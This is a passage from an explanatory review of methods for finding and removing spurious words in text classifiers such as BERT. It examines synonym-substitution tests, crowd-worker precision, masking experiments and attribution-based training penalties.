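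The final step can go wrong even when the label stays the same. The classifier might have learned nothing about "iPhone" but associate "ipod" with complaints, in which case the program would list the wrong word. Trying several replacements helps to distinguish the two cases. If "smartphone" and "handset" leave the prediction unchanged and only "ipod" changes it, the problem is probably "ipod". The test hides that difference because it pools accuracy over all N replacements. If four replacements leave accuracy at 90% and a fifth lowers it to 60%, the pooled accuracy is 84%, and a δ of 5 points would keep the original word on the list because of that one replacement.

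A classifier can also be sensitive to the form of a word without having learned any link between that form and a label. *Brittlebench* (2026) tested current language models with typing errors and changes in spacing, which rarely alter what a reader understands. Accuracy fell by several points, even for the largest models. The models handled the unfamiliar forms less well, which does not mean that the correctly spelled words were spurious. An unfamiliar synonym can change a prediction for the same reason.

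### How often did automatic substitutes keep the meaning?

Most of the evidence comes from research between 2020 and 2022 on synonym attacks, which replace words in a text until the classifier gives a wrong answer. The best known attack is TextFooler. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented it as preserving both meaning and grammar. TextFooler picks replacements whose counter-fitted word vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original word's vector, a threshold that Wang and colleagues adopted.

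Morris and colleagues took 100 successful rewrites from each combination of attack and dataset and showed each one, next to its original, to ten judges. The judges rated from 1 to 5 whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28, and those of a second attack, which uses a genetic algorithm, averaged 2.70, both below the 4 that stood for "agree". One TextFooler rewrite turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

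Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds at which people did agree, and chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the two words and 0.98 between the vectors of the two passages. They also added a grammar checker. With these constraints, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp and from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB film reviews. Removing only the limit on word similarity raised the Yelp figure to 74.6%. Most of the changed predictions had therefore depended on substitutes that were not close enough in meaning to the original words.

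TextFooler usually changes several words per text, whereas Wang and colleagues' test changes only one, so ratings of single replacements are closer to what the test does. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) collected 100 word pairs from each of four attacks, and another 100 per attack with some of the surrounding text. Judges rated from 1 to 7 their agreement that each change preserved the meaning, with 5 labelled "somewhat agree".

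| Source of replacements | Rated above 5, words alone | Rated above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors (TextFooler) | 22% | 24% |
| WordNet | 21% | 13% |
| BERT's guesses (BERT-Attack) | 4% | 7% |
| BERT's guesses (BAE) | 0% | 3% |

The fall from 21% to 13% for WordNet suggests that many of its replacements were synonyms for another sense of the word. For example, WordNet lists both "commend" and "urge" as synonyms of "recommend", but only "commend" fits in "I highly recommend it". *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 26,600 replacements that a WordNet attack had made in news articles. Only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, 75.4% belonged to a different sense, and most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

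Chiang and Lee also used WordNet to sort the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of each attacked word. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in a different sense, and 1.55 were other forms of the word. WordNet listed none of these relations for the other 27 or so. This count probably underestimates the number of acceptable substitutes, because WordNet leaves some out and Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to judge the remaining words. A cosine threshold would also exclude some of the 30, but it wouldn't do much to remove synonyms in the wrong sense. Cosine similarity scored 0.627 at distinguishing them from synonyms in the right sense, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

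These results overstate the share of bad replacements in Wang and colleagues' test. An attack searches for words that fool the classifier, and unsuitable words do so more easily, while the test uses every replacement it finds. The difference largely disappears if we count only the replacements that change the prediction. Suppose 50 of 200 new sentences keep the meaning and 150 don't. If a sound classifier changes its prediction on 2% of the first group and 20% of the second, it changes 31 predictions, and 30 of them come from bad replacements.

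Bad replacements cause the most errors with words that express an opinion, which the test should remove from the list of spurious words. Replacing "bread" with "dough" may make a review read oddly, but it doesn't change the customer's opinion. Replacing "ambitious" with "pushy" turns praise of a film into criticism, so a classifier that handles both words correctly should change its prediction. That correct change would cause the program to wrongly keep "ambitious" on the list.

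### Four other reasons for a changed prediction

A prediction can change because the substitute is a poor synonym. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, the attack changes a critic's description of a film from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and BERT's prediction goes from 83.9% negative to 99.8% positive. The new wording is much less clearly negative, so part of that change is reasonable.

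**Broken grammar.** "Loaf" can't simply replace "bread" in the customer's complaint, because "loaf" needs an article. Morris and colleagues' grammar checker found more errors in half of TextFooler's rewrites than in the original texts. One rewrite included "a grates, lanky flick". The true share is probably higher, because the checker misses many errors. When Chiang and Lee deliberately broke an average of 4.37 verbs per text in grammatical news articles, the same checker reported an average of only 0.97 errors.

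A synonym may change the prediction because it is rare. Automatic attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones, such as "annoying" with "galling". *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) found a frequency gap of at least 0.5 standard deviations between original words and their replacements for four automatic attacks, but only 0.2 when people chose the replacements. If "galling" was rare or absent in the training data, the classifier may not have learned to handle it, so a changed prediction doesn't show that "annoying" is spurious.

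A synonym can change the label because the prediction was already borderline. BERT gave one mixed review in Morris and colleagues' sample a 60.8% probability of being negative. Changing "clever bits" to "clever smithereens" raised the probability of "positive" from 39.2% to 50.4%, just above the 50% needed to change the label. The same rise of about 11 percentage points from 70% would have left the label unchanged. The iPhone review may be a similar case, since the customer praises the remote but also calls it "merely a back up".

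### Changes that accuracy conceals

The test compares accuracy before and after the replacement, so changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 sentences. After the replacement, 10 correct predictions become wrong and 10 wrong ones become correct. Accuracy is still 80%, so the program treats the word as genuine and drops it from the possible spurious tokens, even though a fifth of the predictions have changed.

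A spurious word can easily change predictions without changing accuracy. Imagine 100 one-sentence reviews of Spielberg films in which his name pushes every prediction towards "positive". Without the name, 10 negative reviews that the classifier had mistaken for positive ones get the right label, but 10 lukewarm positive reviews that it had classified correctly only because of the name get the wrong one. Accuracy stays the same because the 10 corrections offset the 10 new errors. Yet all 20 predictions have moved from "positive" to "negative", which is strong evidence that the classifier relied on the name.

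The test therefore works best where the classifier was nearly always right, since almost every change in its predictions then lowers accuracy. This may be so for the SST-2 film sentences, because Wang and colleagues extracted the important words from the training set, where accuracy is usually very high. But the classifier may have partly memorised the training sentences, so that changing any word lowers its accuracy.

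Counting changed predictions instead of comparing accuracies avoids the cancellation. It also doesn't require correct labels, so a developer could include any unlabelled text that contains the suspect word.

### Spurious words the test can miss

A spurious word will pass the test if its synonyms carry the same correlation. Restaurant customers who write "burgers" are probably talking about the same places as those who write "hamburgers", so both words may go with the same label. Even if only one of them appears in the training data, BERT's pre-training has given them similar internal representations, so what the classifier learns about one will partly carry over to the other. Replacing "burgers" with "hamburgers" then doesn't change the prediction, and the program wrongly classifies "burgers" as genuine, an error that is more likely the closer the synonym is in meaning.

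Names have the opposite problem, because they have no synonyms. Neither "Hitchcock" nor "director" means the same as "Spielberg", and a search for similar words might return neighbours like those that counter-fitting found for "British". If the program finds no replacement, it has to keep or drop the name without evidence. The final list for Amazon kitchen reviews includes the brand names Cuisinart, Pyrex, Breville and Zojirushi, which people judged to be spurious. Since these have no synonyms, the program must have used other brands or related words if it tested them.

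### Synonyms in current language models

Researchers now run similar tests on large language models, usually by having another model rewrite the text. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three sets of questions and on versions in which Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, had replaced words throughout. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, replacing words lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 percentage points. Rearranging the sentences without changing the words lowered it by only 1.64 points. Kostić and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely heavily on particular words.

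Their own example suggests another explanation. One question asks for the theory in which the psychologist Abraham Maslow ranked human motives, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The rewritten version changes the answer to "Ladder of necessities" and a wrong option from "Goal-setting" to "Objective-establishing". "Hierarchy of needs" is the accepted name of the theory, and a student who knew it could fail to recognise "Ladder of necessities". Llama had instructions to preserve specialist terms but did not always follow them.

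Two other results fit this explanation. On SQuAD, where models find the answer in a given passage, the rewriting left the answer unchanged, and scores fell by an average of 3.38 F1 points. On MMLU, larger models' scores fell more than smaller models' did, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop. Models that know more terms can lose more points when those terms disappear, while the smallest model scored only 13.3% before the rewriting and could hardly do worse.

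*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) replaced medical terms with synonyms from a specialised biomedical tool and kept the versions closest to the original. These replacements often had little effect on accuracy. The effect was smaller than in the study by Kostić and colleagues, as one would expect from better synonyms, but the comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

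Both experiments measure a model's overall sensitivity to wording, but a spurious-token test has to show which words the model relied on. Kostić and colleagues changed many words in each question at once, so their results can't show this.

### Better versions of the test

The simplest improvement is to record how far the probability moves as well as whether the label changes. The label changes when the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49 but not when it falls from 0.95 to 0.55, which is a much larger effect. Averaging the signed changes also shows whether the substitution tends to raise or lower the probability. In the example of the 100 Spielberg reviews, the average probability of "positive" would fall clearly even though accuracy stayed at 80%.

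Control words can show how much of the change comes from replacing any word. For each suspect, the program could choose words in the same sentences that occur about as often in the training data but have little importance for the classifier, and replace them with words as rare as the suspect's replacements. If replacing the suspect changes 12% of predictions and replacing the controls changes 9%, only the remaining 3 points are evidence against the suspect. Matching the frequencies matters because adversarial attacks so regularly replace words with rarer ones that *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses this pattern to detect them, by exchanging rare words for common ones of similar meaning.

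*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), which studies language models that judge whether two database records describe the same thing, includes a similar control. On one specialised dataset, hiding the names raised the paper's measure of disturbed verdicts to between 60.6% and 68.8% in six of nine combinations of model and prompt. None of the other alterations, which included shuffling the order of the information, raised it above 7%. This shows that the verdicts responded to the names and not to alteration in general, but it doesn't show a spurious cue, because a name is legitimate evidence that two records match.

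Better replacements would help most with words like "ambitious". Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, stress that a good substitute must both resemble the original word and fit the sentence. The low ratings for BERT's guesses show that fit alone isn't enough, since "terrible" fits wherever "wonderful" does. Michalopoulos, McKillop and colleagues (2021), in *LexSubCon*, therefore combine the context with synonyms and definitions from dictionaries, and check how each candidate affects the meaning of the whole sentence. That check needs care, because Chiang and Lee found that a common sentence-comparison model rated sentences with antonyms about as similar to the original as sentences with synonyms.

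People can check the replacements instead. Morris and colleagues advise asking raters whether the change preserves the meaning, not whether the two passages are similar, because raters tend to call passages "similar" if they share most of their words. They paid raters $0.02 per word pair and $0.06 per pair of passages. At those prices, getting ten ratings for each of five replacements for each of 50 suspect words would cost $50 if raters saw only the word pairs, and $750 if they saw each pair in five sentences. This brings back some of the manual work that Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid, but only for words already on the shortlist.

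For names, the natural test is to substitute another name of the same kind, as in the experiments with planted actors. This changes the meaning but normally not the correct label. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, applied this test to a toxicity classifier and a sentiment classifier. They took 1,000 online comments from each of four sources. Every comment contained "he", "she" or a similar pronoun, which they replaced with the names of controversial public figures.

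When only the name in a comment changed, its highest and lowest toxicity scores differed by an average of 0.10 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sentiment scores differed by an average of 0.36 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, "I hate Justin Timberlake" got a toxicity score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" got 0.69. Averaged over all comments from Reddit, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 and others lowered it by almost 0.02. The names of controversial people probably produce larger differences than most names would.

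To measure changed labels, Prabhakaran and colleagues divided the number of comments labelled toxic both before and after the replacement by the number labelled toxic at least once, then subtracted the result from 1 to get a distance. If 100 comments are labelled toxic before and 100 after, but only 90 are the same, the distance is 1 − 90/110, or about 0.18, though the total hasn't changed. The average distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the score at which a comment counted as toxic. Borderline cases mattered here too, since scores moved more on comments with weaker signs of toxicity.

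How much a name matters also depends on the fine-tuning data. *You are grounded!* (2020) swapped the two names in short question-and-answer templates. Models fine-tuned on SQuAD often changed their answers, while models fine-tuned on Winogrande, a set of puzzles that uses names interchangeably, mostly didn't.

Exchanging names can also change a prediction for a legitimate reason, as Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge. "He is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores, because the name expresses the opinion. A program that exchanged the two names would record a large change and list both as spurious, even though the classifier had scored both sentences correctly.

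## How accurate is the three-step method, and does removing what it finds help?

Ordinary reviews don't come with a list of their spurious words, so Wang and colleagues asked people to judge the words their method produced after each of its three steps. This shows how much each step improved the results. They then masked the words confirmed as spurious and measured how the classifier's accuracy changed.

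### What the crowd workers judged

Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, judged each word. They saw the word in several sentences and answered "yes" or "no" to the question "does the word determine the sentiment in the sentence". They chose the answer that held for most of the sentences. Wang and colleagues also tried offering "unsure" as an answer, but most workers didn't use it.

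The workers' answers had an intraclass correlation of 0.72, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. Workers also judged 25 words after seeing every sentence that contained them, and 84% of these judgements matched those based on five sentences.

A "no" counts in the method's favour. The paper doesn't spell this out, but the results make sense only if it does, because a list full of words like "terrific" gets a score close to zero. However, "no" is also the right answer for a word like "is", which is neither genuine nor spurious. The workers judged words and sentences, not the classifier. Precision here is therefore the share of listed words that don't determine the sentiment, and the evidence that the classifier relies on those words comes only from the method itself. (Whether one answer can cover every sentence a word appears in is a separate problem.)

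### Precision after each step

The table gives precision at 50, the share of the top 50 words that the workers judged spurious.

| Dataset | After extraction | After cross-dataset comparison | After synonym-substitution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Yelp | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Kitchen | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On SST-2, the top 50 words included one spurious word after extraction, two after the comparison and 16 after the synonym test. The comparison helped very little, probably because film reviewers use many words of praise that restaurant customers rarely use, such as "thought-provoking". The synonym test accounted for nearly all of the increase, even though the automatic synonyms were poor. Still, the workers considered the other 34 words genuine.

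Both later steps helped on Yelp, raising the count from 9 to 15 and then to 28. This result is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues apparently used the film-review classifier, which had not been trained on Yelp's labels.

On kitchen reviews, 39 of the 50 extracted words were spurious. The comparison removed the other 11, presumably words like "Definitely" and "Recommend" that matter in electronics reviews too, so the synonym test had nothing left to improve. The average importance of the confirmed words also stayed at 0.95, which suggests that the list hardly changed.

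Extraction alone did better on kitchen reviews than all three steps together did on the other datasets, so the kind of text evidently mattered more than the number of steps. Kitchen reviews are full of product names such as "Pyrex", which plainly don't determine whether a customer is satisfied.

These are some of the words that the workers confirmed as spurious:

| Dataset | Confirmed words |
|---|---|
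| SST-2 | recycled, seal, sitcom, longest, fallen, qualities, impact |
| Yelp | ambiance, bartenders, patio, burgers, staff, cannot, pancakes |
| Amazon Kitchen | utensils, Rachael, Pyrex, Corelle, Oxo, dehumidifier |

The words printed for SST-2 include no names of directors or actors, although "Spielberg" is the paper's main example of a spurious token. The rarity penalty may have pushed such names too far down the list.

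### What precision leaves out

Wang and colleagues don't compare their lists with a random one. Most words in a review, such as "counter" or "Tuesday", don't determine its sentiment, so 50 words drawn at random would probably have high precision too, perhaps higher than the final SST-2 list. High precision is useful only if the classifier also relies on the listed words.

The paper therefore reports the average importance of the confirmed words, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For the top 50 on SST-2, this average fell from 0.96 after extraction to 0.93 after the comparison and 0.85 after the synonym test. The later lists contain more spurious words, but on average those words matter less to the classifier. The scale is logarithmic, so the decline may be larger than it appears. If the final scores spanned 14 units, as in the invented film and restaurant example, a fall of 0.11 would mean that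 importance, with the rarity penalty applied, dropped nearly fivefold.

Precision also doesn't measure how many spurious words the method missed. That requires recall, the share of the classifier's spurious words that appear in the list. Suppose 16 of the 50 words listed for a film-review classifier are spurious. Precision at 50 is 0.32 whether the classifier relies on 20 spurious words or 800, but recall is 80% in the first case and 2% in the second. Even with its perfect precision on kitchen reviews, the method could have missed hundreds of spurious words, including any that the comparison removed because they mattered in both datasets.

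Estimating recall would require taking a sample of the words that the method rejected, having workers judge them, and testing whether the classifier relies on them. Wang and colleagues don't report such a sample.

The paper also repeats the procedure with integrated gradients in place of attention scores. Precision at 50 was 0.34 with integrated gradients and 0.32 with attention on SST-2, and 0.60 and 0.56 on Yelp, a difference of one or two words. At 10, attention was ahead by one word on both datasets. The two methods give about equally precise lists, but the lists may contain different words. The paper doesn't report how many they share, and changing only λ from 4 to 10 replaced 22 of the top 50. The paper also doesn't state which baseline it used for integrated gradients, and the choice of baseline greatly affected the results in Bastings and colleagues' experiments with planted tokens.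 Because the workers didn't judge the classifier, an attribution method could score well even if it measured the classifier's reliance on words badly.

### Surgeons and physicians

In one of the experiments, the spurious cue was known in advance because the experimenters had strengthened it themselves. For *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues used data from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a collection of 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They took the surgeons and the other physicians, whose biographies use similar words. More than 80% of the surgeons were already men. To make gender a strong cue, they discarded nine-tenths of the female surgeons and nine-tenths of the male non-surgeons. Out of 80 male and 20 female surgeons, for example, 80 men and 2 women would remain.

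Their models classified 96.4% of the biographies correctly, and 93.8% after they anonymised the gendered pronouns, so the models made some use of gender. They also listed the gendered words that a fair classifier should ignore. Wang and colleagues used 12 of these words as the correct answers for a BERT classifier: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "himself", "herself" and forms of "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms".

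The method's top ten words were "ms.", "mrs.", "she", "her", "he", "reviews", "been", "favorite", "his" and "practices". Six of them are among the 12 words on the list, which gives a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.50. The top 50 contained nine of the 12, a recall of 0.75. Words outside the list count as errors here, although some, such as "been", may well be spurious too.

This is better evidence than the workers' judgements because it measures recall, but the test was fairly easy. Gendered words made up 6.5% of the tokens in these biographies, so the rarity penalty hardly affected them, and the experimenters had strengthened the cue. A director's name in a collection of film reviews is much harder to find.

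The result may also provide little evidence about the last two steps, because extraction alone could have produced this list. Wang and colleagues mention no second set of biographies for the cross-dataset comparison, and "she" has no obvious synonym to substitute.

### Masking the confirmed words

Wang and colleagues then tried to stop classifiers from using the spurious words by masking them in the training texts before retraining the classifier, in the test texts only, or in both. This stage was not automatic, because they masked only words that people had confirmed as spurious. Masking the whole top 50 for SST-2 would have hidden twice as many genuine words as spurious ones.

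The table shows the effect on accuracy when a classifier trained on one kind of review is tested on another.

| Training → test | Accuracy without masking (%) | Masked in training | Masked at test time | Masked in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → Kitchen | 87.43 | +0.29 | +0.07 | +0.33 |
| SST-2 → Electronics | 84.30 | −0.17 | −0.34 | −0.56 |
| Kitchen → SST-2 | 71.45 | +1.37 | +0.11 | +1.37 |
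| Kitchen → Electronics | 98.22 | +0.38 | −0.15 | +0.40 |
| Electronics → SST-2 | 73.05 | +1.03 | −0.11 | +1.03 |
| Electronics → Kitchen | 98.79 | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

The largest gain is about 1.4 percentage points. Masking at test time had almost no effect, and every kind of masking lowered the film-trained classifier's accuracy on electronics reviews. The paper reports one figure per setting, without repeated training runs, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

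The two clear gains are for classifiers trained on product reviews and tested on sentences from film reviews. Brand names such as Cuisinart rarely appear in film reviews, so they can't have been causing many errors there. More likely, without brand names to learn from, the classifier learned more from words that occur in both kinds of review.

Wang and colleagues also tested the classifiers on kitchen reviews that contain confirmed words. The original classifier was right on 99.15% of them. On the reviews it got wrong, accuracy was 0.0 by definition before masking, 0.18 after masking at test time and 0.24 after masking in training. It is unclear from the table whether 0.18 and 0.24 are percentages, like the other figures in it, or fractions.

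They are probably fractions. If the reviews came from the set of 10,000 that the paper describes, the original classifier made at most 85 errors, and correcting one of 85 would give 1.2%. Masking therefore seems to have corrected about 18% or 24% of the errors. But accuracy on all the reviews with confirmed words stayed at 99.15% with masking in training, so the new classifier must have made about as many new errors as it corrected. Training again from a different random start could have had a similar effect.

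### The gap between men and women

The most striking result is for surgeons and physicians, where the masked words were presumably the gendered ones, since the workers had judged only sentiment.

| Masking | Accuracy for men (%) | Accuracy for women (%) | Gap | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.02 | 99.50 | 5.48 | 97.46 |
| At test time | 92.28 | 96.36 | 4.08 | 94.84 |
| In training | 93.26 | 92.40 | 0.86 | 92.66 |
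| Both | 94.46 | 99.06 | 4.60 | 97.34 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that masking makes the classifier fairer, because masking in training reduces the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.48 points to 0.86. But the gap narrowed only because accuracy fell by 7.10 points for women and by 0.76 points for men.

The missing gendered words can't explain that fall, since accuracy stayed high when they were absent from both the training and test data. The problem seems to be training without these words and then testing with them. In a related result, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a recurrent network trained without gendered words gave "she" much more attention at test time than one trained with them. They suggest that the network could respond to a word it hadn't seen in the training biographies because its word vectors were pretrained on other text. It isn't clear why this would lower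 accuracy for women here, because most women in this dataset are physicians, and a stronger association between "she" and "physician" should have raised it.

The gap is also a poor measure of fairness in this dataset, because a classifier that called every woman a physician would be right about nearly all the women and wrong about every female surgeon. Comparing the shares of male and female surgeons whom the classifier recognises would be more informative. In the full set of occupations, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a simple word-based classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons.

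Masking in both stages preserved accuracy but left most of the gap, possibly because other words still revealed gender. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and gendered words from their biographies, the differences between men and women shrank but didn't disappear. A program could still predict a person's gender correctly 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The occupation classifier also gave more attention to words like "women" and "husband" than it had before. Even when a list of spurious words is correct, removing them can leave the classifier other ways to use the same cue.

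### Why removing a spurious cue can lower accuracy

A spurious feature can be useful even when it adds no information. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this with a model that has too few training examples to learn every relevant feature. Suppose the correct output is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are genuine features, and a spurious feature s equals z₁ + αz₂ for some number α. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2, so it contains no information about how z₂ affects y.

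Many choices of weights fit this example. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum, as some common training procedures do. Without s, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0. With s, it divides the weight equally between z₁ and s, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Its prediction is then

z₁ + s = z₁ + (z₁ + αz₂) = 2z₁ + αz₂.

The model now gives z₂ an indirect weight of α, although z₂ did not vary in the training data. The correct weight is 2, and the model without s gives z₂ a weight of 0. Removing s therefore increases the error if α is between 0 and 4, because α is then closer to 2 than 0 is, but reduces the error if α is −1. So the effect of removing s depends on which genuine features vary in the test data and how s relates to them.

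In an experiment on toxic comments, Khani and Liang removed 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese". Average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" fell by 40 points, while accuracy on harmless comments containing the word rose by 19. Khani and Liang say part of the loss was unavoidable because some comments are toxic only when they refer to a particular group, and some of the labels were biased.

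Removing the identity terms lowered average accuracy, but it stopped the classifier from relying on them. Khani and Liang measured this reliance by counting a prediction as correct only if it stayed correct whichever identity term the comment contained. By this standard, the original classifier was right on 74.9% of comments and the new one on 89.0%, because changing the terms no longer affected the new classifier's predictions.

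Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. Suppose the training example above has two spurious features, both equal to 1. The model gives z₁ and each spurious feature a weight of 2/3. Removing one spurious feature raises the weight of the other to 1. A method with high precision but low recall could have this effect, since masking the spurious words it finds may make the classifier depend more on those it misses.

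### Penalising attribution during training

Harkare and colleagues tried to suppress spurious tokens without making a list of them. They proposed Attribution-Guided Masking after finding that their Attribution Drift Score couldn't predict how well a classifier would transfer. During training, the program computes a gradient-times-input score for every token, using the gradient of the training error and the token's numbers in the last layer. It flags the quarter of the tokens in each text with the largest scores, ignoring the sign, and adds a penalty to the training error:

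penalty = 0.1 × (the average squared score of the flagged tokens).

The full version also replaces the flagged tokens with words that a language model predicts from the context. If the predicted label stays the same, training pushes the classifier's internal representations of the original and altered texts closer together. This addition made little difference to the average results.

The program doesn't separate genuine tokens from spurious ones, so a penalty on high attribution will often fall mainly on words that the classifier should use. On SST-2, the workers judged 49 of the 50 words with the highest importance scores to be genuine. The penalty also squares each score. If the flagged tokens are "wonderful", with a score of 0.4, and "Spielberg", with 0.2, then "wonderful" contributes four times as much to the penalty (0.16 compared with 0.04).

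A classifier can also reduce this penalty without changing which words it relies on. The gradient of the training error shrinks as the classifier gives the correct label a higher probability. With a standard two-label classifier, raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 makes the gradient about ten times smaller, and the penalty about a hundred times smaller if nothing else changes. Pruthi and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem with attention. They trained a simple occupation classifier to give gendered words little attention, and those words' share of attention fell from 51.4% to 1.3%. Accuracy stayed at about 96%, compared with 93.8% without those words, so the classifier was still using them.

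To test their method, Harkare and colleagues trained on three of their four domains and tested on the fourth, using eight random seeds for each setting. The table shows the average gap between F1 on the training domains and F1 on the fourth, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| New domain | Full method | Penalty only | Random tokens instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.017 ± 0.006 | 0.013 ± 0.001 | 0.016 ± 0.005 |
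| Amazon reviews | 0.021 ± 0.007 | 0.019 ± 0.004 | 0.018 ± 0.004 |
| Hotel reviews | 0.031 ± 0.009 | 0.032 ± 0.010 | 0.033 ± 0.009 |
| Tweets | 0.244 ± 0.015 | 0.244 ± 0.023 | 0.261 ± 0.020 |

Choosing tokens by attribution made a noticeable difference only on tweets, where the gap was 0.244 with the full method and 0.261 with random selection. Harkare and colleagues take this as proof that attribution helps to identify spurious tokens. But if the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about −0.002 to 0.036, so there may be no difference. Even a real difference wouldn't show that the flagged tokens were spurious, because penalising the most influential words could also help by making the classifier use a wider range of genuine ones.

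The gap, meaning the absolute difference between F1 on the training domains and F1 on new data, can be misleading. On Amazon reviews, F1 was higher than on the training domains (0.935 against 0.914), but this improvement still counts as a gap of 0.021. On tweets, both this method and a competing one, invariant risk minimization, had an F1 of 0.706. The competing method had a smaller gap (0.238) because its F1 on the training domains was slightly lower.

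The experiment also lacks a classifier trained in the ordinary way on the same three domains. The paper's ordinary RoBERTa classifier had an average gap of 0.271 on tweets, but it was trained on one domain at a time, so some or all of the improvement could come from the more varied training data.

### What better transfer can prove

Even if masking a list of words improves accuracy on a new kind of text, the list might contain many genuine words, as with those that Bose and colleagues penalised. To help show whether the choice of words mattered, Wang and colleagues could have masked the same number of equally common words chosen at random and, in a separate run, the domain-specific words that their workers had judged genuine. If those changes had also raised accuracy by 1.4 points, the original gain would not be evidence that the method had found spurious words.

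A cue may still be spurious if removing it doesn't improve accuracy, because a classifier can lose accuracy when it stops using a spurious cue. Grunenwald and colleagues tested this with planted actors' names, using invariant risk minimization, a training method that penalises a classifier if the best way to use its features differs between environments. With a strong penalty, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, and the difference in accuracy between the best and worst kinds of review shrank from 29.6 to 5.5 points. However, pooled accuracy on the test reviews fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. A weaker penalty raised pooled accuracy slightly, to 74.5%, but most of the classifier's reliance on the names remained.

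Even correct information about which words matter may not improve transfer. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) discusses research in which developers trained models to rely on the words that people had marked as justifying a label. It describes the results as mixed and cites a finding that such guidance doesn't necessarily help on texts from another domain.

Transfer improves most when the new data contain the cue but reverse its relation to the label. Grunenwald and colleagues built such a test from ten pairs of occupations in the *Bias in Bios* collection. In the two training environments, 99% and 80% of people had the gender typical of their occupation, and the test data reversed this pattern. Invariant risk minimization raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose by 38.8 points but reached only 47.1%, still below chance.

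Film reviews hardly ever mention "Cuisinart", so they don't reverse its meaning in this way. Swapping brand names in kitchen reviews before and after masking would directly measure how much the classifier relies on them, even if accuracy on film reviews didn't change.

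## What do other detection methods find that this one misses?

The three-step method scores words one at a time, so it can't detect cues that span a phrase, such as a film rating. It also can't detect cues in word order, text length, formatting, or the overlap between two sentences.

Overlap between sentences is especially hard to see in word scores. Suppose a classifier decides that a first sentence entails a second because the second contains no new words. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) points out that even a successful attribution method would highlight every word, which wouldn't reveal that the classifier relies on overlap. Averaging scores over a dataset doesn't help either, because the shared words differ between examples.

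### How UNMASK proposes and filters patterns

Ravuru and Srivastava search for such cues with UNMASK, a program they described in August 2026. It expresses each candidate cue as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. For example, one line returns true if the second sentence has more than 1.5 times as many words as the first. Code can count, compare and combine conditions, so it can describe cues based on length, overlap or formatting as well as single words.

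GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, proposes the patterns. For MNLI, UNMASK gave it 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and prompted it for up to five patterns per batch. This produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after the program removed duplicates and repaired or discarded faulty code. Hiding the labels prevents GPT-4o from fitting patterns to them. But GPT-4o's training data may well have included papers about the known cues in MNLI, so finding those cues isn't fully independent evidence that it can discover new ones.

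The program then runs each pattern's code on all 5,000 examples and uses the odds ratio to measure how strongly the pattern is associated with a label. If 80 of 100 examples with a pattern are contradictions, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. If a third of the examples without it are contradictions, the odds are 1 to 2, or 0.5. The odds ratio is 4 divided by 0.5, or 8.

With hundreds of candidates, some will look predictive by chance, so UNMASK tests each pattern on 70% of the examples, with a correction for the number of tests, and again on the remaining 30%. It ranks the patterns that pass both tests by a score that gives equal weight to the strength of the association, the share of the label's examples that contain the pattern, and how often the pattern predicts the label correctly. The ten highest-ranked patterns go on to the next stage.

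### Removing a pattern and measuring the effect

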